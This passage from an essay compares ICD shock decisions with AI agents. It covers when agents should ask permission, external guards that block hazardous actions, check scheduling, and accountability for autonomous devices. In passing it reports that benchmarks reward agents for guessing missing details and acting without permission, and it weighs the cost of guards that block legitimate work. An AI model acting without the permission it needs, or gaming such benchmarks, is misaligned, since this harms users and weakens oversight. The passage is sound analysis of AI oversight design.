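Explicit rules worked much better. The three models Pochampally tested scored 97% to 100% when a written policy determined the right decision, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. This suggests that a company can get good behaviour by listing the actions that need permission, much as a doctor programs rate zones. But the test cases were short and artificial, and a list covers only the actions its writer thought of.

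A company can also enforce such rules outside the model. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a guard that blocks an action if a required detail is missing, if the agent can't confirm something it relies on, or if nobody has authorised a binding step. The guard then directs the agent to ask, check or hand over the task. In 144 scenarios, the guard blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable.

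The guard's value depends on how common hazardous actions are. If 20 of every 1,000 proposed actions are hazardous, then at these rates the guard would stop about 18 of them and block between 78 and 245 legitimate ones. Blocking that many needed shocks from an ICD would be disastrous, but most of an agent's blocked actions would only be delayed, so the guard could be well worth having.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame agents' readiness to act on how developers measure success. Many benchmarks count completed tasks, so an agent can earn credit by guessing a missing detail but gets none for stopping to ask. They cite a finding that some graders give a zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a credit card number. The large ICD trials avoided this problem by counting deaths from any cause.

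### Asking when attention is scarce

An agent that asked for approval before every action would be useless, and its user might start approving requests without reading them.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for a schedule between checking an agent's every step and checking only at the end. They observed that people who find an error locate its source, correct it and have the agent redo everything after that point. Their model places checks to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

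This approach relies on the agent being able to redo the work. That is true of a spreadsheet, where a late check wastes some time, but the money from a payment may be gone before a late check happens. The schedule therefore also needs a check before each irreversible step, even if that looks inefficient.

The problem is harder when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask the shared human, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The human is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

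They found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. They also proved that no policy that treats each agent separately is optimal, since every question may delay another agent's answer. Their own policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its losses were on average 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules for when to ask.

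The model covers missing information but not missing permission, and it assumes that people always answer correctly. It still gives another reason to make actions reversible, because a question about moving a file to the Trash uses a person's attention that another agent may need for a question about a payment.

### Who answers for what the machine does

Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices*, worry that it may be impossible to hold anyone accountable for a bad decision that a device makes on its own. A closed-loop device measures something in the body, responds to it and then measures again. Their main example is a brain implant that detects an approaching epileptic seizure and interrupts it with an electric current.

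The implant could work silently or show the patient a traffic light for seizure risk. A patient who sees a red light, stays on a ladder and falls is partly responsible for the fall. A patient with the silent version agreed to the implant but can't be held accountable for a particular seizure. That leaves the programmer, the manufacturer and the regulator, and Kellmeyer and colleagues fear that responsibility could be spread so thinly among them that nobody bears it.

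They give the ICD as a current example because the patient has no control over a false shock. The ICD record only partly supports them. Investigators can often trace a wrong decision to a particular rule and to whoever chose it, but even then it is not always clear that anyone is culpable. For example, a cancelled shock led to a 66-year-old man's death, but the rate limit his doctor had chosen was within the official range.

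The gap is probably wider for agents. Kellmeyer and colleagues argue that a machine has no real autonomy if an engineer has fixed all its responses, but has some if it learns and its engineers can't fully predict it. By that definition, a standard ICD has no real autonomy and an AI agent has some. If an agent misreads an instruction, the error may not trace back to a single rule that someone chose. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also reports concern that accountability for AI actions is becoming harder to trace.

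Kellmeyer and colleagues recognise a drawback of keeping a person in the loop, which is that the person becomes more responsible for the outcome. Someone who approves hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day could be blamed for one they had no realistic chance of checking. In the blog post *Mind the accountability gap*, Kellmeyer (2016) adds that some patients may prefer to leave decisions to the device so that it doesn't keep reminding them of their illness.

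*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* takes the firmer position that devices can't be responsible, so the people who make, prescribe and use them must be. It would let patients hand over larger decisions as long as they can understand, challenge or interrupt what the device does. Patients can't do any of these things during VF, but they can decide beforehand whether to have the shocks switched on. An agent's user can usually decide beforehand what to allow and also intervene while the agent is acting, so a design that permits neither is harder to excuse.

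Kellmeyer and colleagues recommend human oversight at key decision points, informed consent, and an international task force that includes patients. The first two are easier to apply to agents than to ICDs, because an agent's decisions usually leave time for oversight. The task force would not settle who pays when something goes wrong. *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a recent review, still treats responsibility for a device's bad decision as an open question.

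### Which ICD practices carry over

AbuBaha and colleagues recommend that an AI which treats heart rhythms should only propose treatments, while a simpler supervisor vetoes anything outside approved limits. They also recommend that doctors be able to override the system, that it log when and why it acted, and that its software be updated only under supervision. After release, they would monitor how often it gives treatment as well as how accurately it reads the rhythm, because patients can be harmed even while accuracy looks stable.

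This advice suits most agents better than it suits ICDs, because a supervisor that wrongly vetoes a shock may kill the patient, while wrongly vetoing an email only leaves it unsent. AbuBaha and colleagues conclude from MADIT-RIT and similar trials that automatic treatment should be cautious and slow to escalate. They say little about patients who died when working devices never fired. Those deaths show that caution is safe only if there is still time to act later.

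Supervision can also be partial. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of automatic pumps for blood-pressure drugs, describes a scale from giving advice, to acting once a clinician confirms, to acting alone with an emergency override. An AI agent could use all three in one task, depending on the action.

| ICD practice | Use for an AI agent |
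|---|---|
| Act without asking | Only if delay would do more harm than a wrong action |
| Wait and check again | Yes, and often for much longer than an ICD can |
| Try the milder treatment first | Yes, for example by archiving a record before deleting it |
| Let people set limits in advance | Yes for known irreversible actions, but no list will cover everything |
| Replay old recordings to test a change | Partly, because an agent may respond differently each time |
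| Compare settings in randomised trials | Yes, but a new model may need a new trial |
| Record what led to each action | Yes, including the agent's assumptions and the actions it decided against |

No prominent critic seems to have disputed the comparison between ICDs and AI agents, probably because few people have made it. Engineers do cite ICDs as a precedent for other medical devices. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, for example, cites them as existing machines in which both too much and too little treatment could be fatal. That precedent is reasonable for a machine that controls blood pressure, but it doesn't support letting an agent send emails without asking, because failing to send an email rarely endangers a life.
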